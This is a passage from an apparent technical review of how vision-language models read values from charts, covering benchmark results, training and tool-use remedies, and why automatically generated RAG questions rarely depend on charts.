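Singla and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, separately on each of the four new sets of questions. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored 0.7 for being correct and 0.3 for following the required format. Numbers had to be within 0.1% of the answer key, so a reading of 36.9 for a bar of 37 got no credit for correctness. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the language model.

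The table shows accuracy on 100 images that the model hadn't trained on.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Sub-questions | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Chat | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Image only | 21.5% | 39.3% |

Singla and colleagues trust the direction of these changes more than their size, because the test set was small, they trained only one small model, and part of the gain may come from learning the answer format. They put more weight on 200 questions from other sources, 27 of them from CharXiv. On these, accuracy rose from 40.9% to 58.4% after training on the rewritten questions, and to between 48.6% and 52.6% after training on the other sets.

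They conclude that training can reduce reliance on text. The results show that the model got better at answering questions about images, but not why. The reward did not distinguish answers based on the image from lucky guesses, and the comparison measured accuracy only with the image present. If the benefit came from making the model guess less, training on the image-only questions should have worked best on new sources, but training on the rewritten ones worked better.

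### Changing the chart

A model that answers from the question or from memory should give the same answer when the chart changes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *CHARTOGRAPHER*, tested this with 440 questions about 321 charts from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. They used GPT-5.2 to build the new charts:

1. GPT-5.2 looks at a chart and writes out its data and, separately, the code to draw it.
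2. The program redraws the chart, and GPT-5.2 compares it with the original and corrects it up to five times. People review the difficult cases.
3. GPT-5.2 writes a program that generates ten new sets of data with different values, rankings or trends but the same labels and layout.
4. GPT-5.2 writes another program that calculates the correct answer from each set of data.

Because the answers come from the data, no one has to read them off the new charts. If GPT-5.2 misreads a bar of 37 as 36 in the first step, the new charts and their answers still match.

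The redrawn chart with the original data is a control. If a model does badly on the new data but not on this control, the redrawing isn't the cause. The table shows average accuracy for nine proprietary models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and six small open models. The last column covers only the questions that each model answered correctly on the original chart.

| Charts and models | Original | Redrawn, same data | New data | New data, if original was right |
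|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, proprietary | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| ChartQA, open | 83.1% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 85.1% |
| CharXiv, proprietary | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 72.6% |
| CharXiv, open | 35.2% | 37.5% | 34.6% | 47.3% |
| ChartMuseum, proprietary | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% | 57.9% |
| ChartMuseum, open | 27.5% | 26.7% | 23.5% | 41.0% |

New data made little difference to scores on ChartQA. On CharXiv, proprietary models did slightly better with new data than on the original charts, but slightly worse than on the redrawn ones, which are often sharper. This is some evidence that their CharXiv scores don't depend heavily on remembering individual charts and answers.

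Only ChartMuseum shows a large drop. Proprietary models scored 12 points lower with new data, even though redrawing alone made no difference. Memory could explain this, but the charts with new data could also be harder. People wrote each ChartMuseum question for a particular chart, and new data can make a clear comparison much closer. In one example, a line for metals prices peaks in May 2024 on the original chart and in December 2024 on a new one, where the axis doesn't label December. GPT-5.4 answered correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose November, the nearest labelled month. Jiang and colleagues checked by hand that the redrawn charts were about as hard as the originals, but that check didn't cover the charts with new data.

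The wrong answers help distinguish misreading the chart from answering without using it. When proprietary models answered the original ChartMuseum question correctly, they answered 57.9% of the new versions correctly. They gave a different wrong answer in 32.7% of cases and wrongly repeated the original answer in 9.4%. For open models, the figures were 41.0%, 43.2% and 15.8%. Repeated answers therefore made up less than a quarter of the proprietary models' errors and just over a quarter of the open models'. Among the proprietary models, GPT-4.1 mini repeated its original answer least often, in 6.1% of cases, and GPT-4o most often, in 13.5%.

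These rates are only a rough measure of how often models ignore the chart. Sometimes the new data leave the correct answer unchanged, so a model that didn't use the chart would still be marked correct. A model that does use the chart can also repeat its old answer by chance, especially when there are only a few possible answers.

One question about a timeline of activities asks which "time waster" lasts longest, and the chart marks only a few activities as time wasters. All three models that Jiang and colleagues examined in detail still answered watching television when a new chart changed the correct answer. GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same explanation both times, which is consistent with answering from memory or not reading the new chart. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also reused most of its explanation, but it moved the start of television watching from about age 1–2 to age 3–4, so it may have read the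 new chart and misjudged the lengths.

Models reused many more claims from their earlier explanations when they repeated an answer than when they changed it. This is weak evidence of memory, because two explanations for the same answer will have more in common anyway.

### Results by type of reasoning

ChartMuseum labels its questions by the kind of reasoning they require. The next table shows how often models answered correctly with new data after getting the original right.

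| Model | Textual | Either | Both needed | Visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.2% | 61.5% | 66.4% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.0% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 51.1% |
| Average, nine proprietary models | 78.7% | 62.0% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Average, six open models | 48.2% | 46.4% | 41.3% | 33.1% |

ChartMuseum has only 142 questions in total, so some individual scores are based on few charts. Still, both averages fall steadily from textual to visual questions. On textual questions, the models had to find new labels and numbers in the image, and the best models nearly always did, so they were clearly using the picture. They had much more trouble when the answer depended on comparing or measuring marks.

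The same problem appears in a CharXiv question about how many bars exceed 0.25. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o all correctly counted two on the original chart. With new data the correct answer was three, but they answered four, five and one. Several bars ended close to 0.25, so a small reading error could change the count.

### When a description comes with the chart

The text in a question is usually short, but a chart in a report has paragraphs of text around it. In *CFBenchmark-MM*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether added text helps or interferes. Their benchmark contains 9,356 questions about charts, tables and diagrams from Chinese financial research reports. Three models answered with the question alone, with a description of the image written by GPT-4V, with the image itself, and with both the description and the image. The table shows their average scores.

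| Model | Question alone | With description | With image | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 29.4 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 29.3 | 34.7 | 38.5 | 41.7 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD-7B | 25.5 | 32.6 | 39.7 | 42.0 |

All three models did better with the image than with the description. But adding the description to the image lowered GPT-4V's score by more than 4 points, and by 8 points on arithmetic questions. Li and colleagues explain that GPT-4V's own descriptions contain only part of what is in the image, so they add no new information. That would explain why its score didn't rise, but not why it fell. GPT-4V may have relied on its incomplete description for things it could have read from the image.

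The other two models gained 2 to 3 points, probably because GPT-4V had read some of the images better than they could. This is the clearest sign in these tests of a model relying on text instead of the picture, but it comes from a single model released in 2023.

### What attention can show

Some researchers look for text dominance inside the model. When a language model produces a word, each layer assigns a weight, called attention, to every token in the input. The weights control how much each token contributes to the layer's output. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, compared the average attention to each kind of token:

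text dominance = (attention to text / number of text tokens) / (attention to image / number of image tokens)

A value above 1 means the average text token gets more attention than the average image token. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's value rose from about 2 in its first two layers to 33 in its last two. But the input had about 119 text tokens and 3,584 image tokens, so the image tokens together still got 95% of the attention in the first two layers and 54% in the last two.

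Average attention per image token is particularly misleading for charts. Most of a bar chart is empty background, and a question about one bar depends on a few small regions, such as the top of the bar and the nearby tick labels. A model that focused on those regions and ignored the background would be reading the chart sensibly, but its average could be very low.

The experiments also show that text dominance is a poor guide to how much a model uses the image. When Wu and colleagues removed 90% of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, text dominance in the last layers fell from 15.6 to about 3.5, whether they removed tokens at random or kept the most informative ones. But accuracy fell from 33.2% to 30.3% with random removal, while it was 33.7% when they kept the most informative tokens. The test used exam questions, where losing most of the image may matter less than it would for reading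 a value.

Wu and colleagues also sorted the questions by text dominance, a measure of how much the model attends to the text relative to the image. Removing the image cut accuracy from 30% to 10% on the questions with the highest text dominance and raised it from 15% to 20% on those with the lowest. They conclude that the model gives the image too little attention when it matters most. But the model still depended on the image where text dominance was highest, and they caution that attention doesn't measure cause and effect.

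This may be partly because information moves between tokens. In the bar chart experiments in the previous section, the words naming a series carried information from the legend by the middle layers. A later layer that attends to those words is using information from the picture, but this measure counts it as attention to text.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B for signs that the models were answering without using the image. They suggest that a model may answer directly from its textual prior, or may form a false internal picture and answer as if it had seen one. Better-written questions would help only with the first problem. Their probes could partly distinguish answers that stayed the same without the image from answers to questions where the model had said it needed the image. But an unchanged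 answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image, because a model can read an answer correctly from an image and also guess it correctly without one.

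## What makes models read values more accurately?

The largest gains so far come from letting a model measure a chart with code instead of judging it by eye. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested an open Nvidia model on a hard set of professional charts. It got 15.9% of the questions right without tools and 39.4% when it could run Python and crop the image. Training raised the score with tools to 50.6% but barely changed the score without them.

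Other methods help with different steps. Converting a chart to a table mainly helps a model calculate with values after reading them. Training on coordinates helps it measure more accurately, and training it to point at the relevant part of a chart helps it find the right mark.

### Converting the chart to a table or code

In this approach, one model writes out the chart's data as a table and a language model answers from the table. The language model can be a text-only one that is good at arithmetic. For the bars of 37 and 35, it would receive two labelled numbers and subtract them.

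Converting the chart to a table doesn't make the values easier to read. If the first model reads the taller bar as 36, the table contains 36 and the answer is 1 instead of 2. The language model doesn't receive the chart, so it can't detect the mistake, and every later answer that uses this bar will also be wrong.

A table also omits colours and positions. In *Union Is Strength!*, Liu, Li and colleagues describe a question that asks for the sum of two bars identified by their shades of blue. The table listed the right values but no colours, so the language model couldn't answer. Their system therefore gives a VLM both the chart and the table, and uses a language model to split the question into smaller ones. On a sample of PlotQA's numerical reasoning questions, this raised the accuracy of Gemini Pro Vision, an early Google model, from 17.0% to 45.2%. That gain comes from the table and the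 question splitting together. DePlot, which converts the charts to tables, had also trained on other PlotQA charts, which helped.

Specialized converters can be precise on familiar charts and fail on unfamiliar ones. DePlot has only 282 million parameters, but among PlotQA readings within 5% of the true value, its median error was 0.05%, compared with 0.12% to 0.98% for the VLMs in *PlotPick*. On box plots, however, DePlot scored 24.8%, while the VLMs scored 64% to 97%. A box plot shows a minimum, two quartiles, a median and a maximum for each group, but DePlot returned only one number per box.

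A model can also write code that redraws a chart, then compare the result with the original to find misread values. GPT-5.2 did this when it rebuilt charts for CHARTOGRAPHER. Writing the code doesn't correct a misread bar, because the code uses the same readings, and the comparison catches small errors only if the model can see a difference of a few pixels.

*Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) gives contour maps and three-dimensional surfaces as examples of charts that don't reduce to a useful table. Even a correct table can make a question harder. Supplying the true coordinates for the FUGU scatter plots lowered accuracy on questions about many points.

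*ChartArena* (2026) trains models to state the chart's type, what it compares and how it is organized before writing out the data. This could help with the structure of the table, but strong models already get that right. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 charts, and it produced the correct rows and columns for 194. It had difficulty with the values. On 50 charts, its average error was 1.3% when the values were printed on the chart and 7.2% when they weren't. Asking for one value at a time didn't help.

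### Training a model to extract values

He and colleagues then built ExChart-Bench, a set of 3,600 charts with no printed values, of which 744 are real and the rest synthetic. For the real charts, they erased any printed values with image editing software and measured the marks with WebPlotDigitizer. A model receives each chart with a table that has only the headings filled in, and has to supply the missing numbers, which total 33,757 across the set.

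They score each number by

error = |answer − true value| / largest value on the chart

On a chart whose largest value is 40, reading a bar of 2 as 3 counts as an error of 2.5%, although the answer is 50% too high. If a model returns a table of the wrong shape, every value in it counts as a 100% error.

The next table gives the average error in percent. The last three rows show the same small model after different kinds of training.

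| Model | All | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.4 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0 | 13.7 | 22.4 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 25.5 |
| Trained on single marks | 11.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
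| Trained on whole charts | 5.9 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Trained on both | 4.9 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

Models often smoothed over sudden spikes in line charts and misjudged pie slices larger than half the circle. A bar of zero height could cause errors in the values after it. On axes with large numbers, models sometimes wrote too many or too few digits. Errors also grew towards the end of a table, perhaps because models partly estimated each value from the ones they had already written.

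ExChart, the training method used by He and colleagues, follows the order in which people learn to read charts. In the first stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns to give the coordinates of a single mark on a pair of axes or a circular grid, using 40,000 synthetic images of each kind. In the second stage, it learns to convert charts into complete tables, using 50,000 synthetic charts. Training updates the last four layers of the vision encoder, the adapter, and a small set of weights added to the language model. The method therefore aims to improve both what the encoder records and what the language model extracts from it.

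Training cut the overall error from 16.0% to 4.9%, but not all of this drop came from better reading. The untrained model returned unusable tables for about 10% of the charts, which may account for more than half of its error. The improvement in reading is clearer on scatter plots and radar charts, where unusable tables were less common.

Most of the improvement came from training on whole charts. Teaching coordinates first reduced the overall error by only about one percentage point. It nearly halved the error on bars but slightly raised it on line and pie charts, so the evidence for this stage is mixed.

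The trained model beat much larger ones overall, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate on bar and line charts, the most common types in company reports. The comparison favours the trained model because the synthetic test charts came from the same process as its training charts.

He and colleagues don't consider the model reliable enough to work unsupervised, so they tested it with people checking its output. Twelve participants each processed 24 real charts. They first clicked on known points to calibrate the axes. The program then reversed the interpolation formula to turn the model's values back into positions, and drew them over the chart as movable markers so that participants could see whether each marker sat on top of its bar.

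Participants took about 33 seconds to calibrate, check and correct a chart with 15 values. They all wanted to use the tool again, but rated the accuracy of the uncorrected values at only 3.7 out of 5. For line charts, checking 15 values took about 36 seconds, compared with about 58 seconds for nine values in an older tool, ChartSense. The comparison is rough because the ChartSense times come from a different study with different charts.

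### Cropping, zooming and measuring with code

Cropping is the simplest tool. The model selects a rectangle and receives an enlarged copy of that part of the image, as *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes. Cropping the original image can restore detail lost when a system shrinks a page, as with the scanned A4 page in the first section.

Other tools do part of the reading for the model. The toolkit in *Beyond Task Success* (2026) includes a ruler that can snap to edges and convert pixels into real units. The toolkit's colour picker returns the exact colour at chosen points, which could help match a bar to its legend entry. A model that can write code can do the whole measurement by finding the pixel rows of two ticks and the bar's top, then applying the interpolation formula.

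Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) includes a detailed record of such a measurement. The task shows a gel, an image in which proteins appear as spots sorted by weight, and asks for the weight range of spot 22. A column of bands with known weights serves as the axis. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved it in these steps:

1. It enlarged the image and cropped the area around the spot.
2. It measured the pixel rows of the known bands.
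3. It located the centre of the faint spot at row 172.
4. It interpolated on a logarithmic scale and got 48.7 kilodaltons, within the correct range of 40 to 50.

The spot is only 4 or 5 pixels from the 50-kilodalton level, so a small mistake would have changed the answer. The printed label "22" is at row 159, where the same calculation gives about 53 kilodaltons. Grok 4.7 answered 50 to 70 after viewing the image 20 times, apparently because it relied on the label and its arrow instead of the spot. Code makes the measurement precise, but the model still has to choose the right thing to measure. GPT-6 Astra got the right answer just by looking at one enlargement.

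VIALS-AA covers scientific images in general, not only charts. Models get code and inspection tools for its 161 tasks, and a task counts as solved only if the model answers correctly in all three attempts. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%.

Inspecting charts more did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored 60% and 59%, respectively. Models also differed in consistency. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% in all three attempts. The average cost per task ranged from $0.02 to $1.77, with GPT-6.1 Sol at $0.06.

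Every model had tools, so these scores don't show how much the tools helped. In EpiCurveBench, using code sometimes lowered scores when models cropped the charts badly.

### Training models to measure

Chartography, the test on which Nemotron improved so much, contains 100 questions that professionals wrote about charts from their own fields. For about half of the questions, they set a range of acceptable answers based on how precisely a person can read the chart. For example, the accepted range for a question about a growth chart is 100 to 101 centimetres, so 101.5 is marked wrong. Garre and colleagues kept only questions that at least one leading model got wrong, which partly explains the low scores.

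The best model tested without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45.0% in July 2026. Models often followed the right curve but read the wrong value from it. Longer reasoning raised scores by a median of 4.5 points across 12 models, but the models often kept reasoning from a misread value instead of correcting it.

Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, the company that built Chartography. They trained Nemotron 3.5 Super with reinforcement learning on other professional charts, rewarding it only when its final answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Chartography and on ChartMuseum, which other researchers built.

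| Test | Training | Without tools | With Python and cropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Before | 15.9 | 39.4 |
| Chartography | After | 16.1 | 50.6 |
| ChartMuseum | Before | 70.5 | 79.4 |
| ChartMuseum | After | 72.3 | 85.8 |

On both tests, the tools alone helped more than the training did. The vision encoder stayed fixed, so training couldn't improve what the encoder recorded. Training mainly made the model measure more often. On Chartography, the share of attempts in which it ran no measuring code fell from 39% to 12%.

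One ChartMuseum question asks which country in a certain wage band has the longest working week. South Korea's bubble overlaps the lower edge of the band, but its centre is just inside. The original model judged the bubble's position by eye and answered New Zealand both times. The trained model used code to locate the gridlines and bubbles, converted the bubbles' centres into values, and correctly answered South Korea both times.

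Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, reward the measuring itself. Before they train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on answers, they teach it to zoom and to draw lines from a point to the axes. A line earns

reward = max(0, 1 − d / T)

where d is its distance from the correct position and T is a quarter of the image's width or height. In an image 600 pixels high, a horizontal line that is 6 pixels off still earns 0.96. On the example's axis, that is the difference between 37 and 36, so the reward teaches rough placement much more strongly than precise reading.

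Teaching the model to use tools and then rewarding its answers raised accuracy from 41.2% to 43.5% on CharXiv and from 31.7% to 38.8% on ChartQAPro. Rewarding answers without teaching the tools first gave 42.0% and 37.6%, so the tool training added 1.5 and 1.2 percentage points. On charts, 83% of the trained model's tool calls were zooms and only 9% drew lines.

Most other work on reinforcement learning for charts measures general accuracy, not errors on values that aren't printed on the chart. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked better than training on worked answers, and that a model learned more from ten difficult examples than from 6,000 simple ones. Singla and colleagues' reinforcement learning also improved answers about images in general, but they didn't show whether the model read values more precisely.

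### Pointing at the right mark

*CURV* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to point to the part of the chart that each reasoning step depends on. A program marks that part on the chart, and the model sees the marked version before its next step. For a question about product B, the model could point to the legend entry first and then the bar.

The test used synthetic charts with questions at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers that fell within various margins of error.

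| Questions | Training | No error allowed | Within 5% | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Before | 50.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Easiest | After | 66.8 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
| Hardest | Before | 19.4 | 26.7 | 36.9 |
| Hardest | After | 24.3 | 32.2 | 42.5 |

On the easiest questions, the share of exact answers rose by 16 points, and the share of answers off by more than 20% fell by 11 points, so most of the gain came from removing large errors. Choosing the wrong mark or miscalculating can easily cause errors that large, but misjudging a bar by a few pixels usually can't. Pointing therefore probably helps more with finding a mark than with measuring it.

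Marking the relevant part of the chart in place worked better than cropping to it. With cropping, 69.6% of answers to the easiest questions were within 5% of the correct value. A crop may cut off the axis or legend that the model needs next.

Training only on pointing can damage other skills. In *ChartProbe* (2026), this training raised an InternVL model's score for locating things on bar charts by 19.5 points but lowered its simple reasoning score by 17.9 points. Training on several skills together avoided the loss.

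### Comparing the remedies

The gains below come from different models and tests, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Remedy | Main step it repairs | Measured change | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table or code | Calculating | 17.0% to 45.2% correct, with questions split up | Extra model calls | Contour maps, surfaces, questions about colour |
| Extraction training | Measuring | 16.0% to 4.9% error | One round of training, then a small model | Sharp spikes, zero-height bars |
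| Cropping and code | Seeing detail, measuring | 15.9% to 39.4% correct | More steps per question | Faint marks, long series cut into pieces |
| Reinforcement learning with tools | Choosing to measure | 39.4% to 50.6% correct | Training, plus tools for every question | Almost no gain without tools |
| Pointing | Finding the mark | 60.4% to 75.3% within 5% | Training data with marked regions | Questions with many steps |

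For a few important charts, it is probably best to use a strong model with code, then have a person check the extracted values drawn over the chart. For thousands of similar charts, a small model trained for extraction is cheaper, provided the charts resemble its training data.

That condition is a problem for charts in company reports, which often combine bars and a line on two axes. ExChart's training and test charts each contain only one kind of mark. He et al. expect the method to extend to combined charts but haven't tested it on them.

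## Why do questions generated from documents avoid the charts?

Unlike a model answering set questions, a model writing questions from a company report can avoid the charts, and it usually writes about the text instead. Sahu, Chilukuri and Hetrich (2026) had models write questions from the annual reports of S&P Global, a financial data company. Only 84 of the 1,093 questions (7.7%) were multimodal, meaning they involved more than text.

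Sahu and colleagues suggest that models may prefer text, and that the written descriptions stored with the images may leave little need for the images themselves. Their experiments fit the second explanation but don't distinguish it from the first. The instructions they gave the models and the kinds of images in annual reports could also account for part of the result.

### How MiRAGE writes questions

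Many companies search their documents with a system that retrieves relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which then writes an answer. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To find out how well such a system works on its own documents, a company needs questions with known answers, and experts take a long time to write them. Sahu and colleagues, who work at the engineering company ABB, built MiRAGE to write them automatically. (It has no connection with *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues' study of missing images.)

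MiRAGE works in six steps:

1. **Describe the figures.** A VLM writes a short description of each figure and table, which the program stores with the image.
2. **Split the document.** A language model divides the document into passages and keeps each figure together with its caption and description.
3. **Choose a role.** From the main topics of the documents, a model picks a field and an expert, such as a financial reporting analyst. Later steps instruct the model to act as that expert.
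4. **Gather related passages.** A model checks whether a reader could understand a passage by itself. If the passage mentions a missing figure or an undefined term, the model writes search queries, and the program adds useful passages that it finds. It then repeats the check.
5. **Write a question and answer.** The model lists the keywords in each passage, looks for concepts that connect them, and writes a question that requires more than one passage.
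6. **Verify.** A model checks that the question makes sense by itself, that the passages support the answer, and that general knowledge wouldn't be enough to answer it.

The last step tests whether answering a question requires the passages, but not whether it requires the image. Suppose a description of the earlier bar chart includes the fact that product B overtook product A in 2021, and another passage includes the fact that B had just gone on sale in Japan. A model could generate a question about which product took the lead after entering a new market. The question connects two passages and would pass every check, but a reader could answer it without looking at the chart.

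According to the software's PyPI download page, *A Multiagent Framework for Generating Multimodal Multihop QA Datasets for RAG Evaluation*, the current version doesn't score its questions unless the user turns scoring on. A company that keeps the default settings could therefore get a test that hardly involves its charts and not notice.

### What the scores measure

Sahu and colleagues scored the questions on several qualities. For faithfulness and relevance they used the methods of *Ragas* (2023), a standard set of measures for RAG systems. A language model breaks each answer into separate statements and checks them against the source passages:

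faithfulness = statements the passages support / all statements in the answer

Suppose an answer states that product A sold 35, product B sold 37, and new packaging explains the difference. If the passages support only the two sales figures, the score is 2/3, or 0.67.

A high score doesn't mean that the answer agrees with the chart. If a description gives the taller bar as 36, a judge that relies on the description will count an answer of 36 as supported, even if the chart shows a different value. An answer drawn entirely from ordinary paragraphs can also get a perfect score.

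For relevance, a model writes several questions that the answer would fit, and the program measures how similar they are to the actual question:

relevance = average similarity between the actual question and the new ones

The number of hops is the number of steps needed to connect the evidence. For visual grounding, a model judges how each question is connected to the image. The PyPI page for the software's first release lists a similar measure, "visual dependency", and describes it as whether answering requires the image. An answer can agree with the image even when answering doesn't require it, because an accurate description of the image can supply the same answer.

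The table shows the results for four collections of documents, each scored with two models.

| Documents | Model | Faithfulness | Relevance | Hops | Visual grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global annual reports | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 | 2.84 | 0.21 |
| S&P Global annual reports | GPT-5 Mini | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.42 | 0.28 |
| UN vehicle regulations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.38 |
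| UN vehicle regulations | GPT-5 Mini | 0.96 | 0.82 | 2.60 | 0.45 |
| Biology preprints | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.92 | 2.35 | 0.42 |
| Biology preprints | GPT-5 Mini | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.55 | 0.42 |
| New York Times articles | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| New York Times articles | GPT-5 Mini | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.24 |

On the annual reports, the sources mostly supported both models' answers, and the questions connected two or three pieces of evidence. But visual grounding was low everywhere and especially low on the annual reports, where Gemini had its worst score. Both are small models from 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

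The visual grounding scores in the table, 0.21 and 0.28, are too high to be the share of all questions that need an image. If the 84 multimodal questions had each scored 1 and the other 1,009 had scored 0, the average would have been 0.077. Either the average covers only the multimodal questions, or questions about text can also score above 0. In the first case, the scores are equivalent to about 18 to 24 fully image-dependent questions out of 1,093.

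### Do descriptions make the images redundant?

Sahu and colleagues examined the 84 multimodal questions and suggested that the descriptions had made the images partly redundant. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time to see what changes. For two of the 14 annual reports, they generated questions with the full program and six altered versions.

| Version | Faithfulness | Relevance | Hops | Visual grounding |
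|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.92 | 0.41 |
| Images without descriptions | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.34 | 0.62 |
| Descriptions without images | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.72 | – |
| No gathering of related passages | 0.93 | 0.82 | – | 0.21 |
| No verification | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 0.32 |
| No expert role | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 0.11 |
| Passages of fixed length | 0.84 | 0.79 | 2.01 | 0.26 |

Without the descriptions, the models wrote questions that depended more on the images (visual grounding rose from 0.41 to 0.62), as the redundancy explanation predicts. But the average share of an answer's statements that the sources didn't support rose from 3% to 29%. Some of this increase may come from the scoring, because a judge that relied mainly on text would reject even a correct reading of a chart. Given how often models misread charts, though, many of the unsupported statements were probably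 wrong.

The reverse experiment, which kept the descriptions but removed the images, lowered faithfulness only from 0.97 to 0.93. Sahu and colleagues conclude that a language model without vision could run MiRAGE if it had descriptions of the images. The small drop also shows that the faithfulness score reveals little about charts.

A preference for text could also explain why grounding is higher without descriptions. Removing a description makes the image more necessary, but it also removes text the model could have used instead. Counting how many questions use a figure's passage at all, and how many of those need the image, would help distinguish the two explanations. A preference for ordinary text would mainly lower the first number, while redundant descriptions would mainly lower the second. Sahu and colleagues count multimodal questions only for the full set of reports, not for each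 version in the ablation.

The ablation shows that the expert role also affects visual grounding. Removing the role cut visual grounding to 0.11, a larger change than removing the descriptions made, even though the images and descriptions stayed the same. The questions also became easier, so acting as an analyst may lead the model to look at the figures more instead of falling back on simple questions about the text.

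Two reports are also a small sample. The full program scored 0.41 on those two but 0.21 or 0.28 on all 14, depending on the model, so the choice of reports or model can change the score by about as much as removing the descriptions did.

### Evidence from other question writers

If descriptions make images redundant, a model that writes questions from an image alone should produce fewer questions that can be answered from text. Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026) provide a small test of this in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 35 questions from images of figures in computer science papers. Of these, 26 needed the image, 5 had their answer in a model-written caption, and 4 had an answer that was recoverable from the paper's text.

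On a second set of scientific pages, none of the 35 questions written from images had an answer in the captions, so captions don't necessarily make an image redundant. But in MiRAGE, the model has the description as input when it writes a question, so it can base the whole question on that text.

The questions that needed images were also very hard to answer. On the 35 in the second set, four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, got none right with only text and between 2 and 4 right with images. Jonah and colleagues attribute this to trouble both finding the right figure and reading it. A RAG system can therefore score low on such questions without misreading a chart, because it may never have received the right one.

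The wording of a question can also make an image unnecessary. *CRIT* (2026) describes this problem in questions that a language model wrote from an image's caption and a paragraph of text. In one case, the question stated what the image showed, so the paragraph was enough to answer it. For the bar chart, such a question might be "Product B outsold product A by 2 in 2021. What reason does the company give?" A reader could answer this from the text alone, even though it mentions a value from the chart.

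Most of the evidence that models prefer text comes from answering questions rather than writing them. In *Benchmarking Multimodal RAG through a Chart-based Document Question-Answering Generation Framework*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) collected 100 questions whose answers appeared in both a text and a chart, but with different precision. For example, one text says about a fifth of the world's population lives in a certain time zone, while the chart gives 21%. Models tended to answer from the text even when the chart was more precise. GPT-4o pointed out in 23% of its responses that the two sources overlapped.

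This fits the idea that models turn to text when they have a choice, and it is consistent with the earlier evidence that they usually use a chart when it is their only source. But the test covers how models choose a source for an answer, not how they choose what to ask about, so it supports the first explanation only indirectly.

### Other possible explanations

MiRAGE's prompts suggest further reasons for the lack of chart questions. These reasons are inferences from how the program works, and Sahu and colleagues didn't test them separately.

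The descriptions probably leave out most exact values. The prompt limits each one to a paragraph of under 250 words, and a chart's description has to cover the axes, units, variables and key trends, then end with the main insights. A chart with quarterly sales of two products over five years has 40 values, and few descriptions of this length would list them all. The model would then have the trend summarized in text but would have to measure any missing value from the chart.

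This also limits the redundancy explanation. A description that says sales rose can replace the chart for a question about the trend, but not for one about the height of a bar. If the descriptions leave out exact values, questions that test value reading still require the images, so there must be another reason the models didn't write such questions, such as the difficulty of supplying a correct answer.

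The prompt for writing questions may also favour text. It refers to the material as "text chunks" and instructs the model to connect passages through their keywords. Product names and accounting terms work well as keywords, but the height of a bar doesn't. The prompt also forbids vague phrases such as "the provided figure", so a question about a chart has to identify the chart clearly. This rule makes sense for a RAG test, where the system has to find the chart first, but it makes questions about charts harder to write.

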